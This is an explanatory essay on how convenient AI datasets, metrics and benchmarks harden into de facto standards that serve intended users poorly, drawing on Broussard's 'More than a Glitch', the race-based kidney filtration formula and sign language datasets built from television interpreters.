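# When technical defaults in AI become standards that fail their intended users

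## How a research choice becomes a standard

Technical defaults in artificial intelligence (AI) are the datasets, labels, scoring formulas and ready-made models that researchers and developers adopt because they are available, without reconsidering whether they fit. Most AI work depends on such defaults, since few teams can afford to collect all their own data or train every model from scratch. But some defaults poorly suit a system's intended users, the people its makers say it is for, such as deaf signers for sign language translation. A system can get the top score on its field's standard test and still fail those users. Its makers may have done everything their colleagues expect, which is part of why the problem is hard to notice and slow to change.

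### The parts of a system

In an invented example, developers are building an app that tells foragers which mushrooms are safe to eat. They need a dataset, or collection of examples, in this case photographs of mushrooms. Each photograph has a label, the answer the system should learn to give, such as the name of the species. The developers will probably start with a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on other data (say, millions of everyday photographs), and continue training it on mushrooms. They then test it on photographs that they kept out of the training and score its answers using a formula called a metric. A simple metric is accuracy, the share of answers that match the labels. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that different teams use to compare their systems.

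Each part brings its own assumptions. The photographs may all have been taken by hobbyists with good cameras, in one country and in daylight. The pretrained model's original data may have contained hardly any fungi. Accuracy gives equal weight to mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one and to the opposite mistake, though only the first can put someone in hospital. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy botanists who classify irises, while a person about to eat a mushroom may need 99% or more.

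What a benchmark contains can also differ from what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is how well the score supports claims about the phenomenon. A team can keep raising its score without checking whether it supports those claims.

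### From convenience to expectation

A standard usually begins as a choice that saves time. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took all their test items from easily available data, and another 27.0% took some. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

A convenient dataset can end up being used for purposes far removed from the one it was collected for. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) retell the story of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which the US National Institutes of Health collected from an Indigenous community at the Gila River reservation. Researchers have since used it thousands of times as a practice exercise, often for algorithms that have nothing to do with diabetes.

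Next, somebody publishes the dataset, and many datasets get no further. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language and found that only 51% had results from three or more points in time. It also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% came with a public leaderboard (a ranked table of scores), while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Forty datasets are too few to separate the effect of prestige from that of quality, but having a leaderboard or a prestigious affiliation has little to do with whether the data fit a system's intended users.

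Researchers reuse datasets because they want to compare new methods with older ones, and the older methods have scores only on datasets that earlier teams chose. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that "it has become the default" to pick datasets already present in the literature. Researchers also tend to compare their work against the same older methods. *AgentExpt* (2025), an analysis of 108,825 papers, found that the reuse rate for these methods stayed above 70% in recent years.

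After a while reviewers come to expect the familiar test. Wagstaff complained in 2012 that they did not ask why authors had picked their datasets, or which kinds of example a system got wrong. Of 148 papers with experiments at one major conference, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field that the data came from. *Position* (2026) is a more recent count, covering six large AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. Depending on the conference, between 20% and more than 50% of accepted papers claimed "state-of-the-art" results (the best so far) in their abstracts. The count leaves out rejected papers, so it does not show how reviewers treat authors who make no such claim. But authors have a clear incentive to use established tests, because they can only claim a record on a test that others have taken.

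Developers then build pretrained models into products, and dataset makers build new datasets from earlier ones. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing benchmarks. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) reports that the benchmarks most common on evaluation platforms are all in English, and that some of them have become the basis for translations and local versions. Questions that made sense for one language can therefore become the test for many others.

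Finally, people stop mentioning the limits. Longjohn and colleagues cite the German Credit dataset, a sample of bank customers from 1994. Its documentation mixes up or misdescribes the codes for eight variables, listing tenants, for instance, under the wrong number. A corrected version has existed since 2019, but the original is still widely used. The makers of a dataset on liver disorders added its last column only to divide the records into training and test sets, but researchers mistook it for the diagnosis in many highly cited papers.

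A poor fit with users is harder to spot than those mistakes, which have a right answer that somebody can look up. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harder Than the Task* that the assumptions behind a benchmark tend to be invisible "because they are built into the format". They focus on office work, where an employee often has to find out the goal, who holds the information and who may decide, while a benchmark typically supplies all three at the start. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, 118 (23%) claimed to include at least one such organizational condition. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data, so they have some interest in demand for new tests, though the count is easy to understand and check.

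A default becomes a de facto standard when it is so widely used that researchers expect to see results on it, even though no official body has issued it. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a repository of evaluation results, describes the language-model benchmarks GPQA, IFEval and MMLU-Pro as industry standards in roughly this sense. A formal standard, such as the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), is a written specification issued by a recognised body.

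A de facto standard can be harder to change than a formal one, which has an official text and a procedure for revising it. There may be no one to petition, and even the standard's creators may be unable to withdraw it. DukeMTMC, a dataset of surveillance video that researchers recorded on a university campus without the consent of the people in it, went offline in June 2019. Paullada and colleagues report that copies stayed available and that scientists kept publishing work that used them.

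### How concentrated the use is

Two older studies measured this with Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers, datasets and results that its users helped to edit. In data from 2022, Ott and colleagues found that the top 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the rest combined. In computer vision, the same was true of the top 5%. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the shares were 22% for language and 21% for vision, so use is less concentrated among datasets of the same age. The team estimated that the catalogue held only about a third of record-setting results.

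Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, over the years 2015 to 2020. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If *xᵢ* is the number of uses of dataset *i*, *n* the number of datasets and *x̄* the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The team multiplied the Gini coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020, the median task scored 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this score if 26 papers used one dataset and 7, 4 and 3 papers used the others. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period, with a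 weaker trend in language research.

Koch and colleagues also found that, in the median task, 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for a different task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language research. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their systems on data made for image generation. Koch and colleagues do not treat this borrowing as wrong in itself, since researchers sometimes add new labels that adapt the data to its new purpose. The team also traced more than half of all dataset use to twelve institutions.

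*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of 517 papers on systems that suggest films or products, found 270 datasets, a few of which dominate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 73 papers on SMOTE and its variants, which create artificial examples of a rare category. Three families of datasets, two on microbes and one on glass, each appeared in about half of the papers. Researchers often make several test sets from one source, and in an exploratory test the review found that a method's margin over plain SMOTE tended to be similar across test sets from the same source. Results on ten datasets may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

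Concentration is not inevitable, however. Use of ImageNet, long the most popular image dataset, peaked in 2022, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). Some fields have hardly any common tests.

### The case for shared defaults

Research on models for satellite images is one such field, and its results are hard to compare. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers and counted 401 benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of the papers used none of the top ten. When papers reported the same model on the same benchmark, apparently using the same procedure, most results agreed closely, but 47 of 252 differed by at least five points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one model scored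 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. A relief agency could not use this literature to identify the best model for mapping floods.

Shared defaults make results comparable and let outsiders check a result by rerunning the experiment. They also save money. Koch and colleagues point out that when a rich institution pays to collect and label data, poorer ones can take part in research they could not have funded, and that some data, such as medical records, are open to only a few institutions. Some concentration is also useful because a benchmark needs many users before anyone can judge whether it is good.

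These reasons strongly support having a common test, but give much less support for keeping a particular one. Corley and colleagues want a shared core of evaluations for their field, but they warn that existing satellite datasets often reflect where labels were convenient to collect, and that even a perfectly reproducible evaluation may be the wrong one for a given use.

### What an average hides

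The choice of metric can hide a bad fit even when the data are sound. Suppose 95% of a system's users get errors in 5% of their attempts, and the other 5% get errors in 60% of theirs. If all users make the same number of attempts, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%. The system looks decent by that measure, even though one user in twenty can barely use it.

Now let a second team bring out a rival, again with invented numbers:

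| | Error for 95% of users | Error for 5% of users | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 5% | 60% | 7.75% |
| Second system | 4% | 70% | 7.30% |

The second system ranks first on the leaderboard, although it serves the smaller group worse than the first system does. If the test set contains nobody from that group, the two scores become 5% and 4%, which hides the problem completely.

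The obvious remedy is to report results for each group separately, and Paullada and colleagues cite calls for this. Besides changing the formula, researchers have to decide beforehand which groups matter, record who belongs to them and recruit enough people from each. A test with 200 representative users would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 5% of users, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

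### Where the bias comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three sources of bias. *Preexisting bias* comes from society's institutions or the attitudes of the system's designers. *Technical bias* comes from technical constraints and decisions, as when a screen fits only a few search results and so favours whoever is listed first. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, often because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. Their hypothetical example of emergent bias is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

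Reuse easily creates emergent bias because it brings data and models to users their makers never considered. Bias in a single default can come from several of these sources at once, as in sign language datasets that consist largely of recordings of interpreters at work. None of the three sources is a random malfunction, which is consistent with data journalist Meredith Broussard's argument that such bias is "more than a glitch".

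A default marginalises its intended users if it gives them worse service than others get, pressures them to change how they speak, sign or write to suit the system, or shuts them out of decisions about the design. Worse service is the easiest of these to measure, as long as someone measures it separately for the group. Exclusion from design may not show up in any score, because the tests leave out the tasks that people would have asked for. Ott and colleagues compared what clinicians said they wanted from AI with the available clinical benchmarks. They found no benchmark for the most urgent requests, such as help with documentation and administrative work.

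## Broussard's argument that bias is more than a glitch

Meredith Broussard, a computer scientist turned data journalist at New York University, published *More than a Glitch: Confronting Race, Gender, and Ability Bias in Tech* with MIT Press in March 2023. The book is for general readers and covers face recognition, policing, school grades, disability, databases and medicine. Broussard (2025) sums up the argument in *Investigating AI*, a doctoral thesis about her own work, where she writes that when technology reinforces inequality, it is "a signal that we need to redesign our systems".

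### Glitches, bugs and structural bias

The book describes a glitch as "a mysterious blip", which soon passes and might never come back. A bug is more serious because it makes the software fail, and it "deserves attention". The label matters because developers have to choose which problems to fix, and they can ignore a glitch. A review of the book, net.wars' *More Than a Glitch*, gives an example from the film *Brazil*, in which a fly gets stuck in a typewriter and the authorities take away the wrong man. The result is terrible for him, but the error happens only once, and insecticide and cross-checking would have prevented it.

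Broussard's third possibility is structural bias, in which racism, sexism and ableism (prejudice against disabled people) are "coded into the system itself" rather than being faults in mostly sound technology. The software may do exactly what its makers intended, in which case a search for faulty code will find nothing.

Her example of gender in databases shows how a technical default can carry such a bias. In the 2023 Undark interview *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, she recalls learning at college that a database should store gender as one of two fixed values. This used less memory than a word when memory was expensive, and it matched what most people believed about gender. Memory is now cheap, but schools, banks and insurers still run decades-old systems, and new systems have to exchange data with them. A website may offer users dozens of gender options and then have to reduce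 their answers to two.

Broussard coined the word technochauvinism in an earlier book, *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018). The Kirkus review of *More Than a Glitch* quotes a definition of it as a bias that "considers computational solutions to be superior to all other solutions". Broussard writes code herself and does not oppose computers. She advises using the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book that a parent and child read together.

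Technochauvinism makes structural bias harder to notice, because people who assume that a computer is neutral have little reason to check its decisions. Broussard also distinguishes mathematical fairness, which computers can calculate, from social fairness, which they can't. In her example of two children dividing a cookie, equal halves are mathematically fair, but the children may bargain and agree on a different split.

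### The argument step by step

Broussard's first premise is that computer systems reproduce the patterns of an unequal world. Machine learning models find patterns in historical records, which include records of discrimination. In Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions?* (2023), she cites an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that automated mortgage approval systems were 40% to 80% more likely to turn down borrowers of colour than their white counterparts. Broussard attributes this to training the systems on past lending decisions from a country where lenders had long discriminated.

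The errors will therefore tend to hit the same groups repeatedly. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face analysis got dark-skinned women wrong more than a third of the time and light-skinned men less than 1% of the time. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image of the thief. *More than a Glitch*, a 2023 review in American Scientist, retells a case from education. During the pandemic, the International Baccalaureate replaced exams with grades from a model that used data about students' schools. Isabel Castañeda, a fluent Spanish speaker at a school with a poor record in the exams, received a failing grade in Spanish.

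The third premise is that fixing one failure leaves its source in place. The same review cites the National Football League, which used race to calculate payouts to players with brain injuries, so Black players received less. The league removed race from the calculation after a federal judge intervened. That corrected one formula, but other organisations' formulas could still contain similar assumptions.

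Broussard concludes that biased systems need redesign, regular audits or, in some cases, rejection. An audit tests a system for bias by examining its inputs, outputs and, if possible, its code. Journalists can do this from outside, but a company's own staff can do it more easily because they can see the model and its training data. Whether to reject a system depends on the stakes. In Marketplace's *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says* (2023), she has little objection to face recognition for unlocking a phone but opposes its use by police on live video.

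### A worked example: the kidney formula

One of Broussard's medical examples is a clinical formula, not AI, and is simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. It estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. Direct measurement is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that comes largely from muscle. High creatinine suggests weak kidneys, but muscle mass, diet and some medicines also affect the level.

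Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace how race got into the calculation. In 1999, researchers built an equation using data from 1,628 patients in a study of diet and kidney disease. The study's staff had recorded ethnicity by skin colour. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, citing studies with unrepresentative samples and poor measurements. Their equation came to multiply the estimate for every Black patient by 1.21.

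A new equation followed in 2009. Its developers pooled ten studies, including the data behind the 1999 equation, and kept race as a possible predictor. This time the multiplier was 1.159. If *E* is the estimate from creatinine, age and sex alone, then for a Black patient

reported GFR = 1.159 × *E*

The difference mattered most near the threshold for the US transplant waiting list. A patient needs a GFR of 20 or less to become active on the list, according to DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*. Suppose two patients have the same creatinine, age and sex, and *E* is 18 for both. The patient who is not Black has a reported GFR of 18 and qualifies, but the Black patient's reported GFR is 1.159 × 18, or about 20.9, which is too high. A Black patient's *E* had to fall to about 17.3 (20 / 1.159) before the reported figure reached 20.

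Amaka Eneanya, a kidney specialist, told the Renal Research Institute that this affected her father. In 2019 his estimate was close to 20, and his doctor, using a race-based equation, said he did not qualify. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and its partner hospitals recalculated the scores of 2,225 Black patients with kidney disease. Without the race factor, 743 (33%) moved to a more severe stage, and 64 of those met the criteria for transplant referral.

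In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race. The US transplant network then banned race-based calculations, effective July 27, 2022, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The network later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports on a 2026 study of this policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to a summary by epocrates, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study was not a randomised trial,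 so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

The old race factor was less clearly a mistake than Broussard suggests when she calls it a "racist assumption". *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a medical review, notes that including race made the original equations more accurate. According to *CYSTATIN C*, another review, the 2021 equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it in others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the older equations and warns that the new one would remove a kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults.

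Mohottige and colleagues, however, report that the equations worked poorly in several African countries. In two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe, the factor substantially overestimated kidney function. These findings are strong evidence against treating the factor as a biological constant for Black people. At best it described an average in certain American studies, and an average is a poor guide to an individual patient's muscle mass or diet. The evidence that the factor delayed access to transplants is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the estimates worse overall.

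The kidney formula was also one of many medical tools that used race. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) reports that as of March 2025, race or ethnicity still played some part in 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation. Some of these uses may be better justified than others, but changing the kidney equation did not establish which.

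### Testing the premises

The kidney case is also evidence against Broussard's third premise. Removing one number, and then correcting the waiting list, helped thousands of people even though American society remained unequal.

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) makes the general case for repair by comparing two studies he co-authored. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%. The work took months and revealed discrimination on average, but it couldn't show which firms were responsible. There was also no simple way to change how managers behaved.

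The second study examined an algorithm that helped decide which patients in the United States should receive extra care. It affected about 100 million people. Its makers wanted to predict sickness, but they used the most readily available data, the cost of each patient's past care. Society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help. The researchers could measure the bias by running patient records through the algorithm, and both they and the manufacturer soon had prototypes that fixed it.

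The health case is hard to reconcile with Broussard's claim, in the Marketplace interview about medicine, that "there is no such thing as better data", because the makers could use measures of health that they had passed over in favour of cost. More data can also help when a dataset has too few examples of a group, such as dark-skinned women in face recognition. Her claim holds up better for mortgages, where the records may be complete and still reflect unfair decisions. Adding more of the same records would only reinforce those decisions in the model.

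Broussard and Mullainathan disagree most directly about whether code makes bias easier or harder to see. In Corbyn's 2023 interview, *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, Broussard says that a racist decision becomes "difficult to see or eradicate" once people have put it into code. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make it far easier to find out whether discrimination has occurred.

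Much depends on access to the necessary records, which Mullainathan's team had but a patient or a rejected borrower usually does not. Mullainathan says the benefits require "proper regulation", including stored training data and a regulator with trained auditors, and that the United States lacked it. He also accepts that better algorithms will not remove structural bias from society. He and Broussard are closer on these points than the titles of their works suggest, since she is "very optimistic" about audits.

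They differ more over which problems computers should handle at all. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), written just after Mullainathan's article appeared, described a split between "bias-fixers", who want to correct algorithms, and "bias-blockers", who want to keep them out of some important decisions. Broussard belongs partly to both camps. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023), she rejects the idea that people should use AI for everything once developers have fixed the bias. In her view, even a perfectly accurate face recognition system would increase policing in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, because of how police would use it.

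Another difficulty is that the term "structural" can be used to explain any outcome. If a repair fails, a critic can say that the bias was structural, and if it succeeds, the critic can say that the real source remains, so no result could count against the theory. Broussard's examples do not fully answer this objection, because a book of failures has no comparison group of systems that worked, or that failed and recovered after a simple repair. Her own experience with medical AI was mixed. After treatment for breast cancer, she ran her mammograms through an open-source program, which correctly marked the suspicious area. (Kirkus Reviews wrongly states that the program missed her cancer.) But her surgeon told her that the doctors had not needed such help, because they could already read the images clearly.

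A reader commenting on the Undark interview objected that an image generator that draws most chief executives as men is only mirroring reality. Broussard could accept that description, since she says data represent "the world as it is", but she disputes treating such output as neutral or as a guide to what should happen. A lender that copies past decisions also mirrors reality, but it still denies applicants loans.

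Reviewers were mostly favourable. Sim (2024), in *More Than a Glitch*, praised the personal stories and plain language. American Scientist's reviewer, an expert on disability and technology, found the disability chapter the least compelling and its call to action weaker than those in the other chapters. The chapter recommends design thinking, which asks designers to empathise with users, but the reviewer objected that non-disabled designers often see disabled people as objects of pity and would do better to talk to them. This is a significant weakness in a book about "ability bias", because the chapter has less on how to change technology for deaf and blind people than other chapters have on policing.

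Recent research gives Broussard some support on a narrower point, that technical repairs are often not used outside the laboratory. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from leading conferences and organisations over ten years. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one, and only 20 (10.6%) recommended how to apply their findings in real systems. Biases that researchers had reduced in experiments were still present in widely used products. This could also support Mullainathan, because if good repairs exist and companies do not use them, the obstacle may be a lack of incentives or regulation rather than a limit on what repair can achieve.

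### Four signs of more than a glitch

Broussard gives no checklist for telling a glitch from something deeper, but her premises and the history of the kidney formula suggest four signs.

| Sign | What to look for | In the kidney formula |
|---|---|---|
| It persists across versions | The failure survives an update that was meant to improve the system | The multiplier of 1.21 became 1.159 in 2009 |
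| It falls on the same group | Results for each group separately show the same people losing out | Only Black patients had to reach a lower *E* to join the waiting list |
| New systems inherit it | Developers reuse the data, labels, components or assumptions behind it | The 2009 equation reused data and an assumption about race from the 1999 one |
| The usual metric misses it | The score stays the same or improves while the group is worse off | The race factor improved average accuracy |

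These signs make Broussard's argument easier to test, because a failure can lack all of them. For example, if a faulty update crashes a captioning service for everyone and a repair the next morning ends the problem, her argument does not help explain the failure.

One sign alone is weak evidence. The wrong codes in the German Credit dataset have persisted for years, and new studies keep inheriting them, but nobody has shown that they harm a particular group, so they look like a long-lived bug. The sign that separates bias from ordinary error is that the errors fall on the same group. The other three signs help show whether a single patch is likely to be enough. A system may be too new to show persistence or inheritance, so their absence in a new system proves little.

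A problem can show these signs and still be fixable. The health algorithm consistently disadvantaged Black patients, and testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this, but its makers could correct it by changing what it predicted. To do that, they had to question the use of cost as the label, which a team that only tries to improve its score has no reason to do.

### Where "baked-in as standards" comes from

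Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) wrote that some "misaligned decisions are now baked-in as standards" in sign language AI research, a claim that sounds like Broussard's. The five researchers, all deaf or hard of hearing, reviewed 101 papers for *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*. Their two examples of such decisions were using benchmarks that consist only of recordings of interpreters and using pretrained models whose biases researchers do not fully understand. They warned that these choices could marginalise the technology's own target users.

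Maartje De Meulder, one of the 2024 review's five authors, linked its phrase about standards to Broussard's title a year later. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025), an article on AI and deaf people's language rights, summarises the review and adds: "To echo Broussard (2023), these are 'more than just glitches'". The phrase about standards follows directly, so a reader could easily attribute the whole sentence to Broussard. De Meulder also changed what had become standards from "decisions" in 2024 to "biases" in 2025.

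Broussard uses a similar image in Corbyn's interview, saying that racism, sexism and ableism are "baked into our technological systems because they're baked into society". But she is describing how society's prejudices enter technology, while Desai and colleagues describe how convenient choices become a research field's habits.

The two explanations can both be true of the same system, but they require different evidence. To support Broussard's explanation, a researcher has to connect a failure to inequality outside the laboratory. Desai and colleagues' account calls for a record of who chose a default, why, and how many later projects copied it. Under their account, a research field also has more scope to fix the problem itself, since it can replace a benchmark without first ending prejudice against deaf people. But Desai and colleagues doubt that this will happen while hearing researchers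 who do not sign make most of the decisions.

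## Sign language AI: interpreter recordings, written labels and borrowed models

Sign languages are full languages with their own grammar, vocabulary and regional varieties. German Sign Language, for example, is a separate language from German. More than 70 million people worldwide use sign languages, according to *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Signers use their hands, face, head and body together, along with the space around them. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In many sign languages, raised eyebrows mark a yes/no question, and a shake of the head can make a sentence negative even without a sign for "not". A signer can slow down a verb to mean "slowly", or assign a person to a spot in the air and point back to it later. A flat hand can represent a car, and its path shows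 how the car drove or parked. No dictionary could list every such movement. Signs with a fixed dictionary form may make up less than 60% of what people sign.

Most AI research that takes signing as input is on either recognition, which identifies the signs in a video, or translation, which turns signing into text in a language such as German or English. Some datasets have one sign per clip, which researchers call isolated signing. Others contain continuous signing, in which people sign whole sentences without clear breaks between signs.

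### How the review worked

Desai and colleagues, the five deaf or hard-of-hearing researchers who warned that misaligned decisions had become standards, based the warning on a count of practices in their field. They searched arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review, and found 222 computer science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the words "sign language".

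The team included papers about models that take signing as input and excluded those about generating signing, because generation methods were less developed. For 2021 and 2022 they accepted only published work. For 2023 they also accepted preprints, since these might still be under review. This left 101 papers, of which 21 were from 2021, 29 from 2022 and 51 from 2023. Two people coded each paper for its data, labels, pretrained models and stated motivation, and a third settled disagreements.

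Half of the sample may therefore include work that reviewers later rejected or changed. The sample also misses papers not on arXiv and papers in languages other than English, and counting papers doesn't measure how well finished products work. The numbers on datasets and models are fairly reliable because anyone can look up which dataset a paper used. Judging whether a paper's introduction misrepresents deaf people is more subjective. The team deliberately had no hearing members so they could discuss hearing colleagues' biases openly, and they acknowledge that their own education and literacy may not be typical of deaf communities.

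### Television interpreters as the test

The 101 papers used 43 public datasets. Sixteen contained recordings of only deaf or hard-of-hearing people, 11 of a mix of contributors and three of only interpreters. The documentation for another 12 did not identify the signers. Desai and colleagues think this reflects an assumption that everybody signs the same way, or that the differences don't matter.

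Of the 60 papers on continuous signing, 41 used the three interpreter-only datasets, all of which come from broadcasts. The datasets include BOBSL, a collection of BBC programmes with British Sign Language interpreting, and the PHOENIX weather recordings. One version of PHOENIX, PHOENIX-2014T, became the standard benchmark for sign language translation.

*RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014 T* (Koller, 2017) describes how a group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany made the dataset of the same name. They recorded the interpreted news and weather on the German public television channel PHOENIX from 2009 to 2011. Annotators labelled the signing in the weather forecasts of 386 broadcasts. Speech recognition software transcribed the spoken German, and people corrected the transcripts. The dataset has 8,257 clips, or about 11 hours of signing, by nine interpreters. The interpreters wear dark clothes in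 front of a grey background, and the picture is only 210 by 260 pixels.

These clips are convenient for computer vision, but they differ from deaf people's own signing. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) points out that the interpreters are hearing and work live. Under time pressure they may leave things out, and German grammar may influence how they sign. Their signing is also mostly about the weather.

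A related problem is that PHOENIX-2014T uses the spoken German as the reference translation of the signing, although the interpreter was translating from German into sign language. Suppose a presenter forecasts gusts of 80 kilometres an hour on the coast, and an interpreter who is falling behind signs only that the coast will be windy. A system that translates the signing accurately will lose marks for omitting the speed, while one that has learned what German forecasters usually say might guess the speed and score higher.

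Desai and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that deaf viewers had trouble understanding interpreters in the same television broadcasts that AI researchers use. They worry that deaf people will have to change how they sign to suit systems trained on such data, which they call a form of "linguistic subordination to technology".

The review did not test whether systems trained on interpreters do worse with deaf signers, but two other studies offer indirect evidence. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) compared five interpreters in How2Sign, a dataset of instructional videos in American Sign Language, and found higher translation scores for those who kept closer to English. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (2026), one system's score on PHOENIX-2014T fell by half, on average, when it translated an interpreter missing from its training data. If the score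 falls that much for a new interpreter in the same studio, it would probably fall further for a deaf person chatting at home. A direct comparison between interpreters and deaf signers would be much stronger evidence.

### Why researchers turned to broadcasts

Researchers had good reason to use television. Sign language data are expensive because they require fluent signers to produce them and annotators who know both languages to label them. Television already had hundreds of hours of interpreting, often with subtitles. BOBSL alone provides 1,467 hours and about 1.2 million sentences. *Seeing, Signing, and Saying* (2025) credits broadcast datasets with a "crucial role" in the progress of sign language translation. Large models would have been hard to train on the small collections that existed before.

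*BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset* (2021) also cautions that all 39 signers in BOBSL use the same formal style and that little of British Sign Language's regional variation appears. It cites evidence that interpreted language differs systematically from other language, and that deaf and hearing interpreters differ from each other. Desai and colleagues credit BOBSL's makers for disclosing these limits, but report that most papers using such datasets do not discuss them.

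PHOENIX-2014T is small, so scale is a much weaker defence of it. The DGS Corpus, which linguists built to study German Sign Language, contains 50 hours of signing by 330 people, including conversations, and its third release came out in 2020. It has more than four times as much signing as PHOENIX-2014T, from almost 40 times as many people. Ni and colleagues attribute PHOENIX-2014T's continuing popularity to its open availability, consistent format and well-aligned labels. These are real advantages for researchers who are short of time, but they don't make the signing more like that of the people who would use a translator.

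### Datasets made with deaf signers

Some newer projects recruit deaf people from the start. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex, both collections of isolated signs from American Sign Language, sought "fluent" deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors. ASL Citizen has 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs by 52 people. Desai and colleagues consider the two datasets an improvement but find exclusions in both. Two of the five researchers worked on ASL Citizen, so this is partly self-criticism.

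Desai and colleagues first question what "fluent" means. ASL Citizen recruited from "trusted groups" without specifying which ones. Sem-Lex defined fluent signers as those who had acquired sign language in childhood. But 95% of deaf children are born to hearing families, and many of these children learn to sign late or never, often because medical practitioners discourage their parents from using a sign language. A system trained without late learners may not recognize their signing. Desai and colleagues accept that a project may have to focus on part of the community, but object that Sem-Lex presented its data as representative of deaf signers in general.

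Both projects also restricted which signs people could contribute. ASL Citizen asked contributors to copy a model signer rather than show their own sign for an idea. Sem-Lex discarded any sign that was not on a list drawn up beforehand. It tried to recruit people of different races, but dictionaries of American Sign Language have historically favoured signs used by white people. The project may therefore have recruited deaf people of colour and then discarded signs they use in their own communities.

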